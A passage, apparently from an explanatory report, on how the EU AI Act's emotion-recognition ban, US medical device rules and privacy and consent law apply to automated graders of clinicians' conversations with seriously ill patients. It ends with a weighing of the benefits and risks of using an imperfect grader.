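Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This matters for graders that process speech, because the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. It does not cover emotions inferred from written text, according to the law firm CMS in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

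Using an automated grader to check a transcript for whether a clinician acknowledged a patient's fear should therefore be lawful, but using one to judge impatience from a nursing student's voice probably isn't. Calling impatience an attitude would not help, because an "angry attitude" counts as an emotion in the Commission's draft. Communication training is also unlikely to count as a medical reason, although a developer might argue otherwise.

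The rules on inferring emotions differ for patients and staff. CMS gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. By analogy, a grader could perhaps be allowed to infer fear from a patient's voice, but the European Commission would class the grader as high-risk. The developer would also have to make sure that the software did not analyse the emotions of the clinician, whose voice is on the same recording.

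The ban still permits the use of some information that transcripts lack. The Commission distinguishes inferring an emotion from detecting something obvious, such as a smile or a raised voice. On that reading, a grader could time a 22-second silence or note that two people spoke at once, as long as it did not use these to infer what the clinician felt.

### US medical device rules

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A tool that only coaches clinicians or marks students has none of these purposes, so the Food and Drug Administration's device rules would normally not apply to it.

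A grader that approves replies to patients is harder to classify under US medical device law. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves, but it does not exempt software that advises patients. If a model tells patients what to do about a symptom, and the grader's approval alone determines whether they see the advice, the FDA could treat the two as parts of one device. Its decision would depend on what the maker says the product is for. A hospital that has a nurse approve every reply has a stronger case for the exemption than one that automatically sends every draft the grader approves.

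### Consent and privacy

To grade real consultations, a hospital has to record people at some of the worst moments of their lives. In the US, federal privacy rules generally let hospitals use patient information to train staff and review their work without separate permission, but an outside company that handles the information must sign a contract to protect it. Some states also require everyone in a conversation to agree before it is recorded. European data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive and requires a specific legal ground for using it.

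Legal permission to record is a low standard for a conversation about dying. Staff should ask patients before the visit, because someone who has just heard that her cancer has spread cannot properly consider a consent form. Patients should also be able to stop the recording at any point, and relatives in the room should have the same choices. Staff should tell patients that refusing will not affect their care.

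Removing names from a transcript may not make it anonymous. Anyone who knows the family could recognise a woman with lung cancer whose daughter is getting married in June. Audio is even harder to disguise because people can recognise a voice. A hospital can reduce the risk by running the grader on its own computers, as the PALLM team hoped to do with a smaller model, and by deleting recordings once it no longer needs them.

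Patients may agree to the use of their recordings for coaching but object to other uses. The hospital should ask them separately about training AI models, because if a company trains a model on the recordings, deleting the files later will not remove what the model has learned. Clinicians also need protection, because if managers can use coaching recordings in appraisals, staff have good reason to switch the recorder off for difficult conversations, which are the ones most worth reviewing.

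### The case for using an imperfect grader

Most clinicians get little or no expert feedback on how they talk to seriously ill patients, particularly after training, so their realistic alternative to an imperfect grader is usually no feedback. Compared with that, the coaching example looks good, since the clinician learns of eight real faults, along with two wrong criticisms and two pieces of wrong praise.

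Training can work even when some of its feedback is flawed, as it did in SOPHIE's trial. Most of the benefit may have come from the practice itself, but the trial can't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. Tools like PAL also cost far less than training with actors.

The argument is weaker if the grader's errors are all in the same direction. A clinician who gets no feedback may remain unsure about an evasive reply, but repeated praise would remove that doubt. The argument is weaker still for examinations, where the grader would replace the school's human examiners. For AI-written replies, its strength depends on what the hospital does now. If a chatbot already answers patients unchecked, the grader in the example reduces the number of poor replies reaching them from 50 to 10. If a nurse reads every draft and catches more than 40 of the 50, having the grader approve drafts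 instead would let more poor replies reach patients.
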